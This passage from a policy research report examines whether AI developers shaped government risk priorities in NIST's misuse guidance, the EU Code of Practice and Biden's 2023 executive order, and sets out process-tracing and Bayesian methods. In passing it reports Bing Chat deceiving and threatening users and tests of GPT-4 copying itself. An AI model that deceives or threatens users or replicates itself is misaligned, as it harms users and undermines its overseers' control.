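The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. But the difference was smaller and statistically inconclusive among obligations in the same rulemaking, where the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed ones (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 2.87). Rulemakings that attract many comments may simply change more overall.

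Most of the obligations the EPA revised had received no comments. Commenters addressed only 684 of the 12,243 proposed obligations, while the EPA revised more than 6,000. Even if it had revised all 684, roughly nine in ten revisions would have had no matching comment. Fan and Yao suggest other causes, including White House review, agencies' own second thoughts on technical matters, legal deadlines and the threat of lawsuits. Opposition also seemed to make little difference. The EPA revised 62.3% of obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter, a difference that could easily be chance.

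These results probably understate the role of companies. Many organisations submit their views as attachments. In the wider collection of EPA comments, 56.8% consisted only of attachments, and the study recovered the text of only 1,634 of these. Companies may therefore have commented, in the missing attachments, on some obligations that seemed to draw no comment. The study also had to infer from the titles of comments whether an organisation or an individual had written them. On a loose definition, organisations were more prominent among commenters on obligations that the EPA reworded than on those it changed in substance. On a stricter one, too few obligations had mostly organisational commenters to test the pattern.

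Fan and Yao first used a text similarity score to separate minor edits from real changes. They then judged the same passages by hand, asking whether a regulated party would have to behave differently. The two readers' judgments agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.82) but hardly at all with the score (0.14). Comparing drafts therefore requires a person to judge what each edit does.

Agencies' statements about comments are also unreliable evidence of influence. The study of 854 federal rules described earlier, Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), found that most citations of comments came with no change to the rule. According to Tran and colleagues, the comments that agencies cited and then rejected came particularly from well-resourced groups. A company that appears often in an agency's explanation of a rule may have had most of its arguments rejected.

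For AI, the closest large study is Tran and colleagues' analysis of comments on 40 federal consultations. In comments of the same length, other organisations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and only individuals cited fewer than businesses. Just 38 commenters, from several kinds of organisation, accounted for 55% of self-citations. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies overwhelm regulators with information.

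But it shows only what commenters supplied, not what officials did with it, because many of the consultations have not led to a regulation. A company that cites few sources may still persuade officials through its reputation or its private knowledge of its own models. To measure companies' influence on officials, researchers need AI documents that exist in more than one version.

### NIST's guidance on misuse

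NIST's guidance on dual-use models is a good test because its subject reflects a choice about which risks to prioritize. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, after receiving comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society.

The focus on misuse came before those comments. The first draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) leaves out bias, discrimination and hallucination (models presenting false statements as fact).

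Executive Order 14110, the October 2023 order from President Biden that led to the guidance, defined dual-use models partly by their potential to help with weapons and cyberattacks. It also included models that could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", which could cover a system that escapes its developer's control as well as a person who uses a system to avoid oversight. The first draft of the guidance narrowed this to the risk that models will "aid deception and obfuscation", which it listed as a misuse risk.

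The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), dropped deception from that list but still quoted the order's definition. It also added a footnote excluding accidental harms to public safety from the guidance's scope. The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main risk | Deliberate misuse | Deliberate misuse, with a footnote excluding accidental harms |
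| Baseline for judging risk | One practice compares the model with other tools that attackers have | The guidance applies to the added, or "marginal", risk from a model |
| Limits on risk | Developers set a threshold for each threat | Developers match safeguards to expected capabilities and consider their tolerance for risk |
| Release when risk is not under control | Modify, delay or cancel | Modify or delay |
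| Testers who try to break safeguards | Rely on outside experts independent of the developer | Consider independence among other factors |
| Risk of model theft | Adjust or halt development until it is under control | Adjust or halt development until it is under control |
| Other organisations' roles | Brief mention | A section on eight groups, from cloud providers to the public |

Commenters claimed several of these changes as successes. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development, had asked NIST to adopt the marginal-risk standard and later wrote that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations". But the Center for AI Policy, which wants stricter rules for developers, also welcomed several changes that matched its earlier advice, such as more detail on timelines (*Comment on AISI's Second Draft*, 2025).

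The marginal-risk change has several possible sources. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which is in the same government department as NIST, had used the standard in a July 2024 report. Jung (2024), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a submission from a technology policy think tank, opened by citing this precedent. The first draft had also told developers to compare a model's help with what attackers could get elsewhere, and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the change as further clarification. The second draft moved towards what companies that release open models wanted, but officials could have made the change without the companies' influence.

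Another request shows why the researcher has to judge substance and not wording. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking. The second draft added a footnote saying that the state of the science might make some objectives hard to achieve fully, which is close to what SIIA wanted. The same draft replaced "aspirational" with "target" in its definition of an objective, so a search for the word would suggest that NIST had rejected the request.

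The new version also reflected ideas from groups outside industry. *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, by the think tank IAPS, proposed arranging the seven objectives around the life cycle of a model. NIST kept its list but added a diagram placing the objectives in a life cycle. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for a way to report misuse after release. The draft had a practice for protecting employees who report problems, and NIST widened it to cover reports from the public.

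The changes most likely to reveal developer influence are the ones that reduce what developers have to do:

- Dropping "canceled" may be minor. The second draft still suggests withdrawing a released model that poses extreme misuse risk, and still tells developers to halt work if they can't protect a model from theft.
- The change on testers matters more, because a developer could now follow the guidance with a team that isn't fully independent.
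- The new approach to risk limits resembles developers' own safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to a model's capabilities. However, GovAI, which is not a developer, had also asked NIST to change its approach to thresholds.

To find out where these changes came from, a researcher would have to code all the comments and check whether anyone other than developers and their associations asked for the changes. NIST warned commenters that their submissions were subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act, so anyone could request the comments.

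The Biden administration's security priorities are a strong rival explanation for the changes. On 24 October 2024, between the two drafts, Biden issued a national security memorandum directing the AI Safety Institute to write guidance on testing dual-use models. The second draft cites the memorandum, adds national security to its stated purpose, and includes long new appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. NIST released this draft five days before Donald Trump took office, so his administration's preferences can't explain the changes. But security officials in the Biden White House could have wanted the appendices regardless of what companies wrote.

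Some commenters asked for work on loss of control. MIRI is a research institute that has long warned about uncontrollable AI. Its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) accepted the focus on misuse but called for later guidance on accidents and misalignment, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked NIST to cover misalignment in the same guidelines or separate ones. The second draft did neither, and the group repeated the request in March 2025. This doesn't show that developers blocked the idea, since NIST may only have wanted to finish the document it had started.

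Developers who liked the draft's scope had no need to defend it in their comments. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), a non-profit supported by leading AI developers, opened its comment by commending NIST for the draft. If developers influenced the choice of misuse as the subject, they did so between the executive order of October 2023 and the draft of July 2024. A researcher could start with companies' responses to NIST's December 2023 request for public input on its duties under the order. A proposal to limit the guidance to misuse, made only by developers, would be much better evidence of influence than anything in the later comments.

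### The EU's list of systemic risks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps developers comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers "systemic" risks from the most capable models, so its drafts show which dangers European officials and their advisers prioritized. The Commission appointed 13 experts to write the code. They began work in September 2024 and received feedback from about 1,000 participants.

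The first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- automated AI research;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- large-scale discrimination.

By the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in March 2025, companies had to assess only four risks: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Discrimination had moved to a longer list of risks that companies could consider, along with other threats to fundamental rights. The final Code, published in July 2025, kept those four mandatory. For other risks, companies are asked to decide which count as systemic for their model.

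This history doesn't fit the claim that developers steered officials away from risks in the developers' own systems. Loss of control stayed on the compulsory list throughout, while officials dropped discrimination from it, much as the UK's AI Security Institute dropped its work on bias. Developers may have wanted that change, because regulators can already look for discrimination in existing models. But a researcher would need comments in which developers asked for the change before attributing it to them.

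In an April 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that monitors lobbying, accused companies of weakening the Code. The report drew on interviews and lobby papers, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. It said model providers, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, had dedicated workshops with the working group chairs. Civil society groups, publishers and smaller companies mostly had to vote on questions with emojis in an online tool.

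The Commission denied the charge through its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, who said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone taking part could contribute through the same channels. The second statement seems to conflict with holding separate workshops for providers, if the report describes them accurately. There is a legitimate reason for such workshops, since the Code applies to those companies and its drafters needed to know how they work, but the workshops would still have given providers more chances to persuade the chairs.

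Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two groups complained to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, alleging that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. The same month, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

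This method compares successive drafts to see whether the provisions that companies disliked changed. The clearest company statement is in a confidential Meta paper from early 2025, which Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes as calling the second draft "regulatory overreach". The next draft shortened the compulsory list, so the timing is consistent with industry influence. However, such a general complaint doesn't identify which provisions Meta wanted removed, and almost any cut would seem to address it. The US government was also pressing the Commission, through a letter from its mission to the EU.

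The drafters could also have shortened the list for legal reasons. The AI Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Simple systems can discriminate too, which is an argument for leaving discrimination out. But the definition also includes harm to fundamental rights, so the drafters had legal grounds for keeping discrimination compulsory. Notes from the working groups might show which argument they used and whether companies had made it first.

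Much of the list predates the Code. A recital of the AI Act, which became law in 2024, already mentions weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Companies had lobbied hard over the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory classed 86% of senior Commission officials' 2023 meetings on it as meetings with corporate interests, and reported that Meta had sent EU governments 134 pages of proposed changes. Large technology companies failed to persuade lawmakers to leave the most advanced models unregulated.

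Some of the recital's language is older still and closely resembles the voluntary commitments that the White House announced with seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in July 2023. Both texts mention lower barriers to developing weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, and models that copy themselves. The companies had therefore agreed to much of this list more than a year before the Code's first draft, and a study that began with that draft would miss that agreement. The published commitments don't show whether the companies or White House officials proposed the wording. Only earlier drafts, emails or the people who negotiated the text could show who did.

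## Can the history of a single decision show who persuaded whom?

Comparing drafts can show that officials changed a text after companies commented, but it seldom shows why. Researchers who can get emails, meeting records or interviews can try to reconstruct how officials reached a single decision. Political scientists call this process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that helps distinguish one explanation from its rivals. He suggests starting with a timeline or a good narrative, then working out which evidence could confirm or undermine each explanation.

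### Four tests for an explanation

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four kinds of test in 1997. Collier, adapting a later version by Andrew Bennett, sorts them by whether passing the test is necessary for an explanation to survive and whether passing is sufficient to accept it.

| Test | Necessary? | Sufficient? | If the explanation passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | No | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible |
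| Hoop | Yes | No | Stays in contention | Eliminated |
| Smoking gun | No | Yes | Confirmed | Somewhat less plausible |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | Confirmed, and its rivals eliminated | Eliminated |

OpenAI asked for a "front door" to the US government, and CAISI later became industry's main contact. This is straw-in-the-wind evidence, since it makes OpenAI's influence a little more plausible, but officials could have had the same idea themselves.

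The theory that companies' comments in 2025 gave the White House its goal of AI dominance fails a hoop test, because the president had set that goal before the comments arrived. If the comments had come first, the theory would have passed the test, but passing would have been only weak evidence for it.

The EU's data centre rules contain 49 words from the lobby group DIGITALEUROPE. This is nearly conclusive evidence that officials used the lobbyists' text, because the match is very hard to explain otherwise. If officials had written the clause in their own words, that would not have ruled out influence, because the lobbyists could still have persuaded them in a meeting.

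None of the AI cases described so far includes doubly decisive evidence. Such evidence might be a complete set of drafts and notes in which officials recorded their reasons for each change as they made it. The notes would show whether or not a company had persuaded them.

The same evidence can belong to different tests, depending on what the researcher assumes. Collier uses a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse's trainer is found dead with a surgical knife on his body. If almost nobody carries such a knife, it is a smoking gun that shows the trainer meant to harm the horse. If the knife is only somewhat unusual, it is a straw in the wind. A researcher who finds the same risk threshold in a company memo and a government order must similarly judge how unusual that threshold is.

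Collier notes that a single doubly decisive test, which confirms one explanation and rules out the others, is rare, but that researchers can sometimes get the same result by combining weaker tests. In "Silver Blaze," Sherlock Holmes eliminates two human suspects and concludes that the horse kicked the trainer, although the evidence against the horse is mostly circumstantial. Elimination works only if the list of suspects is complete, and a study of AI policy could leave out an adviser who influenced the decision.

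Collier also warns in his 2019 addendum to the article that rival explanations don't always exclude each other. Officials who already feared biological attacks may have given AI more attention because a company showed them something new.

### Using odds to weigh the evidence

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, consider the four categories unnecessary because evidence varies in strength by degree. They recommend asking how probable each piece of evidence would be if one explanation were true, and how probable it would be under a rival. The answer to the first question divided by the answer to the second is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, then gives the new odds:

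posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(D | E) / P(O | E) = [P(D) / P(O)] × [P(E | D) / P(E | O)]

D stands for developer influence, O for officials' own preferences and E for the evidence. P(E | D) is the probability of the evidence if developer influence is the true explanation.

Suppose a ministry publishes an AI strategy that ranks biological weapons as the top risk. A researcher wants to know whether a company persuaded the ministry to do this or officials had already decided to, and starts by treating the two explanations as equally likely.

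| Evidence | Probability if the company persuaded officials | Probability if officials had already decided | Likelihood ratio | Odds in favour of company influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 1 |
| The company briefed the ministry on biological risks two months earlier | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 |
| An official tells an interviewer that the briefing changed the ministry's mind | 30% | 10% | 3 | 4.5 to 1 |
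| A search finds no earlier ministry paper that puts biological weapons first | 100% | 25% | 4 | 18 to 1 |

Odds of 18 to 1 equal a probability of about 95%. The largest contribution to these odds comes from the researcher's failure to find a document showing that officials had already decided. If they had, the researcher thinks there is a 75% chance that somebody wrote this down and that the ministry would release the paper, which leaves a 25% chance that the search finds nothing. If the company changed the ministry's mind, no such paper would exist. The search was therefore also a hoop test, because finding the paper would have ruled out the company's influence as an explanation.

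If the ministry instead classifies nearly all its papers on biological weapons, the researcher might have only a 10% chance of finding the document even if it exists. Under the officials' explanation, the search would then fail to find it 90% of the time, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 4 to about 1.1. The final odds would be 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%. A failed search is weak evidence unless the researcher was likely to find the document if it existed.

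The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. Fairfield and Charman suggest giving each explanation an equal chance, justifying some other choice, or publishing the likelihood ratios and letting readers choose their own starting odds. In the original example, a sceptic who starts at 9 to 1 against company influence would end at 2 to 1 in favour.

Fairfield and Charman also recommend measuring evidence in decibels, the unit used for sound, by taking ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Researchers can then add the decibels for each piece of evidence instead of multiplying the ratios. The three pieces in the example total about 13 decibels, well short of the 30 or so (a ratio of 1,000 to 1) that Fairfield and Charman suggest for decisive evidence. Even a ratio of 4, which Bennett used to illustrate a smoking gun, is only about 6 decibels.

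#### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the researcher then finds a newspaper article reporting that the company's briefing changed the ministry's mind. If the journalist spoke to the same official, the article adds almost nothing. Given that the official tells this story, the article is about equally likely whether or not the story is true, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds stay at about 18 to 1. Giving the article the same ratio as the interview would wrongly raise the odds to 54 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

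Fairfield and Charman's rule is to judge each new piece of evidence assuming that everything already counted is known. Their example is an interview in December that matches an article published in May. The interview can't have caused the article, but the interviewee may have learned the story from it. Two pieces of evidence can therefore overlap whichever came first, so the researcher has to ask how they might be connected under each explanation.

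They also warn against comparing an explanation with its bare negation. "The company did not persuade the ministry" could mean that officials had already decided or that a think tank persuaded them, and the same evidence can count differently against each. In the example, the missing paper is strong evidence that officials had not already decided. It doesn't help the researcher choose between the company and a think tank, because either could have persuaded a ministry that had no earlier view. If several sources may have contributed, the researcher can compare more precise explanations, such as "mostly the company", "both equally" and "mostly officials".

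Assigning numerical probabilities lets two researchers see which one they dispute, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that assigning them in qualitative research involves a good deal of arbitrariness. In an appendix, they reworked Fairfield's earlier study of taxes on economic elites, using six observations about Chile's 2005 tax reform to compare her explanation with three rivals. They then changed the starting odds and likelihood ratios to see how much the conclusion depended on them. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, recalls the political scientist Macartan Humphreys telling him that the method exposes judgments researchers had to make anyway.

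### Why biological weapons were prominent in the 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, is a good case for these methods because it emphasized misuse and several groups could have been responsible for that emphasis. Its first substantive part, Section 4, dealt with safety and security and required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, including on the results of tests for dangerous abilities. This rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the threshold was a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The order also directed agencies to study whether AI could help people make biological weapons and to set standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA.

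The order also covered discrimination, workers and privacy, and its definition of a dual-use model mentioned systems that evade human control. But it gave biological misuse much more detailed provisions than loss of control. The timeline below lists events that could help to explain this. The ratings describe how much more likely the evidence is under the favoured explanation than under its main rival. "Weak" means up to about twice as likely, "moderate" means two to five times, and "strong" means more than five times. These are rough judgments that other researchers could dispute.

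| Date | Event | What it favours | Record that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | The US health department asks DNA suppliers to screen orders | Officials' own preferences: strong for the DNA rules, weak for the rest | Drafts showing whether officials started from this guidance |
| March 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body, warns that AI could help to engineer pathogens | Officials' own preferences: moderate | Minutes showing who proposed the warning |
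| March 2022 | Researchers at a drug company report that their software suggested 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours | Shared evidence: weak | White House briefing papers that cite the work |
| March 2023 | OpenAI publishes GPT-4's system card, a safety report that describes expert tests on chemical and biological weapons | Developer influence: weak | Notes of OpenAI's briefings for officials |
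| Spring 2023 | A biosecurity specialist who tested Anthropic's Claude briefs White House officials | Developer influence: moderate | The invitation, and drafts from before and after |
| 16 May 2023 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asks senators for licensing and for tests of whether models can copy themselves | Against developers having kept loss of control off the agenda: weak | White House notes on the hearing |
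| June 2023 | MIT researchers report that chatbots named four potential pandemic pathogens to students within an hour | Third parties or shared evidence: weak | Dated emails passing the paper to the drafters |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies promise the White House that they will test models for biological and cyber risks | No explanation in particular | Drafts exchanged with the companies |
| 25 July 2023 | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns senators about AI-assisted biological attacks | Developer influence: weak | Dates and contents of the briefings he mentioned |
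| October 2023 | RAND, a policy research organisation, confirms that it helped with the order | Third parties: strong for the reporting rules, uncertain for biology | RAND's recommendations and any request for them |

#### What officials already feared

The US government had worried about biological weapons for decades, and in 2016 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, listed gene editing among the threats from weapons of mass destruction. It would therefore be hard to argue that AI developers taught officials to fear biological attacks. Developers might have taught officials that chatbots made such attacks more likely, but that is a narrower claim and much harder to date.

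The National Security Commission on AI's report is the clearest early evidence of that narrower concern in government, since it came out 20 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But industry had some influence on the commission, whose chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and whose other members included people from Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The published report doesn't show whether the warning came from the commission's security specialists or its technology executives, so it is only moderate evidence for officials' own preferences.

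The DNA rules are different because officials had been asking suppliers to screen their orders since 2010, so company influence is hardly needed to explain why officials wanted stronger screening. The rules suited chatbot developers by placing the duty on another industry, but that is not evidence that developers asked for them.

#### What developers told them

If developers persuaded the White House, they must have reached its officials before the order took shape. This hoop test is easy to pass. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector whom Anthropic had asked to test Claude, briefed White House officials in spring 2023. He brought a box of test tubes holding ingredients that could be assembled into a dangerous pathogen. Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that Anthropic had briefed a number of officials on its results.

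A demonstration like that could well have changed minds. But officials who already feared AI-assisted attacks would have been especially keen to see it, so the briefing fits either explanation. The invitation would help distinguish the two by showing whether the White House asked for the briefing or Anthropic offered it. Casagrande is also hard to classify, because he brought evidence from a developer's tests but had worked on biological weapons long before he tested a chatbot.

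The evidence that chatbots could help people plan biological attacks was still thin in 2023. The MIT exercise had no comparison group of students using only a search engine. RAND did run a comparison, and reported in January 2024 that teams planning a biological attack with a chatbot and the internet did not do significantly better, in the statistical sense, than teams with the internet alone. The evidence was therefore probably too weak to bring everyone to the same conclusion, which makes it more important to find out who presented it and what officials believed beforehand.

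Developers can also influence officials through the evidence they choose to release. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point to Microsoft's Bing Chat, which sometimes deceived and threatened users in February 2023. Microsoft never published a report on the incidents. Officials got a briefing on how a malicious person might use one company's model, but no public account of why another company's model had behaved in ways its developer didn't intend. This contrast supports the critics, although OpenAI's GPT-4 system card did describe an outside group's test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources.

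The public testimony doesn't support the strongest version of the critics' claim, that developers talked about misuse to keep attention off their own systems. Altman asked for tests of self-copying models, and Amodei discussed biological attacks and then described systems acting autonomously as a longer-term danger. Developers may have said something different in private. But if the White House had copied the developers' public list of risks, the order would probably have said more about loss of control.

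The companies also disagreed about what the government should do. At the May hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for rules on particular uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself". Her request fits the critics' description of a framing that moves responsibility away from developers. The order instead put reporting duties on the companies that train the largest models, so IBM lost on this point. Anthropic, which wanted a testing regime, got part of what it asked for.

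#### What the Senate hearings add

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) coded 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including those at which Altman and Amodei spoke. She found three ideas, none of them about misuse, that industry witnesses often used and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies are building it in line with American values.

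This isn't strong evidence that developers didn't promote a misuse framing. Leach looked mainly for ideas that relied on visions of technological progress or on industry's version of the public interest, so her method could easily have missed a warning about pathogens. Counting the passages in the same transcripts by type of risk would be a better test.

Her clearest example of senators adopting a company's idea concerns AI's benefits. In May 2023 Altman said that AI might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems couldn't do either. In July the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the qualification. The order of events is consistent with influence, but hopes of curing cancer are so common in talk about AI that Blumenthal could have picked up the idea almost anywhere.

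In other examples, the order of events is a problem. Leach quotes William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia saying that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" and then writes that Senator Cory Booker "invokes the same metaphor". But Booker spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally at the third, in September. She also describes senators as taking up the link between AI and American values after industry representatives had laid it out. Her example is Senator Chris Coons, who spoke at the first hearing, but the fullest industry statement she quotes comes from Rijul Gupta, head of a company that detects faked media, who spoke at the fifth. These senators may have heard the ideas from companies before the hearings began, but the quotations don't show it.

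Industry also made up a smaller share of the witnesses than Leach suggests. She writes that ten of 16 participants were industry representatives, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses. She classes eight of them only as technology industry and three more as both industry and research. One of those three is Yoshua Bengio, who had called for a pause in training the most powerful models.

For the executive order, the bigger limitation is that senators didn't write it, so a senator's agreement with a company doesn't show what White House staff thought. Only the first three hearings took place before Biden signed it. Those hearings do show what companies were saying in public while White House staff were drafting the order.

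#### RAND's part in the drafting

The strongest public evidence of outside influence on the order concerns RAND. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key part in drafting it. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarises the report and connects it to the reporting requirements for developers. Liberty Nation, an opinion site, repeats an unnamed AI researcher's complaint to Politico that RAND, by being the first to recommend key provisions, had moved from "technical assistance" to an "influence operation". The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, that also cites Politico.

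These accounts mostly depend on one article, so a researcher should count them as roughly one source. The letter adds separate evidence. It cites Matheny's own statement, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped the White House draft it, and a RAND spokesperson's later description of this help as initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter accused the order of protecting powerful AI companies, so its description of RAND's role as "outsized" deserves some caution. But RAND's friends and critics agree that it recommended provisions, and the reporting rules are mentioned most often.

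It is less clear whether RAND also put biology in the order. The threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological data might help to answer this. Few people would have chosen that number independently, so a dated RAND memo that proposed it before any government draft contained it would be nearly conclusive evidence that RAND influenced the provision. If an agency's draft had the number first, that influence would be much less likely.

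Even if RAND proposed the biological provisions, its reasons for doing so would still need explaining. Before joining RAND in 2022, Matheny worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House and served on the National Security Commission on AI. RAND may have been repeating ideas that officials, including Matheny, already held. If the White House asked RAND for ways to limit biological risks from AI, then officials had already chosen the subject.

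RAND also received money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Lazzaro (2023) noted that Open Philanthropy also paid for AI policy fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Critics infer that developers' interests reached the White House through this network. But a funder with shares in a developer isn't the developer, and its money matters only if it changed RAND's advice. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, which is critical of such networks, similarly says that the ties of Matheny and Ben Buchanan, a Biden adviser on AI, to another think tank, CSET, don't prove that CSET or its donors dictated their opinions.

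The public record best fits an account in which security officials already feared biological attacks and a small, overlapping group of specialists convinced them that AI needed specific rules. Some of those specialists had worked for developers and others were at RAND. Developers probably made the danger more vivid and may have affected the timing. There is much less evidence that they made biology a priority for officials who would otherwise have ignored it. A White House paper from before spring 2023 could strengthen or overturn this account, depending on how it ranked the risks.

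### How reliable are the records?

An executive order has no public draft or formal comment period, so a researcher has to reconstruct its history from other records, and gaps in those records can favour one explanation.

#### Meeting logs, emails and drafts

The Biden White House published visitor logs, which can show that a company's staff entered the building on a certain date but not what anyone said. The logs also left out phone and video calls. A meeting log is good evidence for a hoop test but rarely for anything stronger. It can also mislead a researcher who looks only for companies. If executives visited five times and biosecurity academics visited 12 times, searching only for company names would make the companies look like the main source of advice.

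The most useful documents are the White House's own drafts and emails. Under US law, the public can't request Biden's presidential records until January 2030, five years after he left office, and some categories may stay closed for up to 12 years. The departments that received drafts, such as Commerce and Homeland Security, have to answer records requests now, but they can generally withhold internal deliberations until the documents are 25 years old.

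Emails from lobbyists are easier to get than emails between officials, because US courts generally don't treat a message from an outsider pursuing its own interests as internal deliberation. Advice an agency requested from a consultant can sometimes be withheld as internal deliberation. An agency answering a records request about the order could therefore release Anthropic's messages but withhold RAND's memos and the officials' own discussions.

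Records requests also reflect the requester's suspicions. Journalists usually ask for messages between officials and named companies. Few ask for everything an agency wrote about AI and pathogens before 2022, the record most likely to support the explanation that officials acted on their own preferences. Researchers should make both requests with equal care and report the results of each.

Drafts with tracked changes can show when a paragraph appeared and whose computer it came from. They don't always show who suggested it, since an official may type in a sentence that a company proposed by phone. They are most informative when read alongside emails from the same day.

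#### Officials who don't know what persuaded them

An official may be honest but wrong about what persuaded them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people often failed to notice what had affected their judgments and gave plausible reasons instead. An official who attended several briefings on AI and pathogens, read news stories about them and talked to colleagues may remember having always been worried. Such mistakes are especially likely with agenda-setting, because it makes a subject seem important without an explicit request. Agenda-setting was also the channel of influence that experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named most often.

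Interviewers can reduce the problem by asking about events instead of causes. "Who sent you the first paper you read on this?" is easier to answer accurately than "What convinced you?", and an email can confirm the answer. Asking several officials separately and showing them their calendars from the period also helps. Officials' memories can still change after a decision becomes controversial. By 2024 Republican senators were attacking the order and RAND's part in it, which gave officials a reason to describe the ideas as their own.

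#### Lobbyists who claim too much

Lobbyists have an incentive to exaggerate their influence because clients pay for results, while officials have an incentive to play it down. Fairfield and Charman therefore treat the evidence as "this person said this" and ask how likely the person would be to say it under each explanation. Suppose a lobbyist would claim credit for a provision 80% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so the boast is weak evidence. If an official would admit that a company wrote the provision 20% of the time if it were true and 2% of the time if it weren't, the ratio is 10, so the admission is much stronger evidence.

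Derek Beach and Rasmus Brun Pedersen, two specialists in process tracing, assess a source's accuracy as a separate step. Fairfield and Charman argue that accuracy can't be judged separately because it depends on which explanation is true. A lobbyist who claims credit for writing a provision is accurate only if they did write it, but one who didn't may seem equally well informed.

Matheny's statement about the order raises the same issue. The head of a research organisation has a reason to emphasise the importance of its work, while a spokesperson under political attack has a reason to downplay it. Because RAND's incentives changed between the two statements, the claims they share are more reliable than either statement alone.

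## What can staff movements between AI companies and government show?

A company employee who joins a government can influence policy without sending a submission. They may help choose which risks a document covers before anyone writes the first draft, so comparing drafts would miss this influence. It is easy to find people who have moved between AI companies and government, in both directions, but much harder to show that any of these moves changed a government's risk priorities.

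Movement in each direction could carry a different kind of influence. People who go from a company into government may bring the company's view of risk. Officials who join a company may have been lenient in office because they hoped for a job, or may use their old contacts to help the company. They may also bring a security agency's view of risk, in which case government has influenced the company. Policy fellows are a separate case, because a philanthropic funder pays them while they work in a government office.

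### Building a dataset

A useful dataset has one row for each move, with the person's old and new duties, the start and end dates of both jobs, and the date when the person and the new employer first discussed the new job. Duties matter because an official who managed chip subsidies had little chance to shape a list of AI dangers. The researcher should decide which ranks and companies count before searching, to avoid widening the definition later to include a famous person.

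No single source covers everything.

| Source | What it provides | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| US financial disclosures | Senior officials' past employers, income and investments | Most junior staff |
| US lobbying registers | Lobbyists' names, clients, fees and the agencies they contacted | Policy staff who lobby for less than a fifth of their working time |
| UK business-appointments letters | The new job, earlier dealings with the company, and limits on lobbying | People who left office more than two years earlier, and applicants who never took the job |
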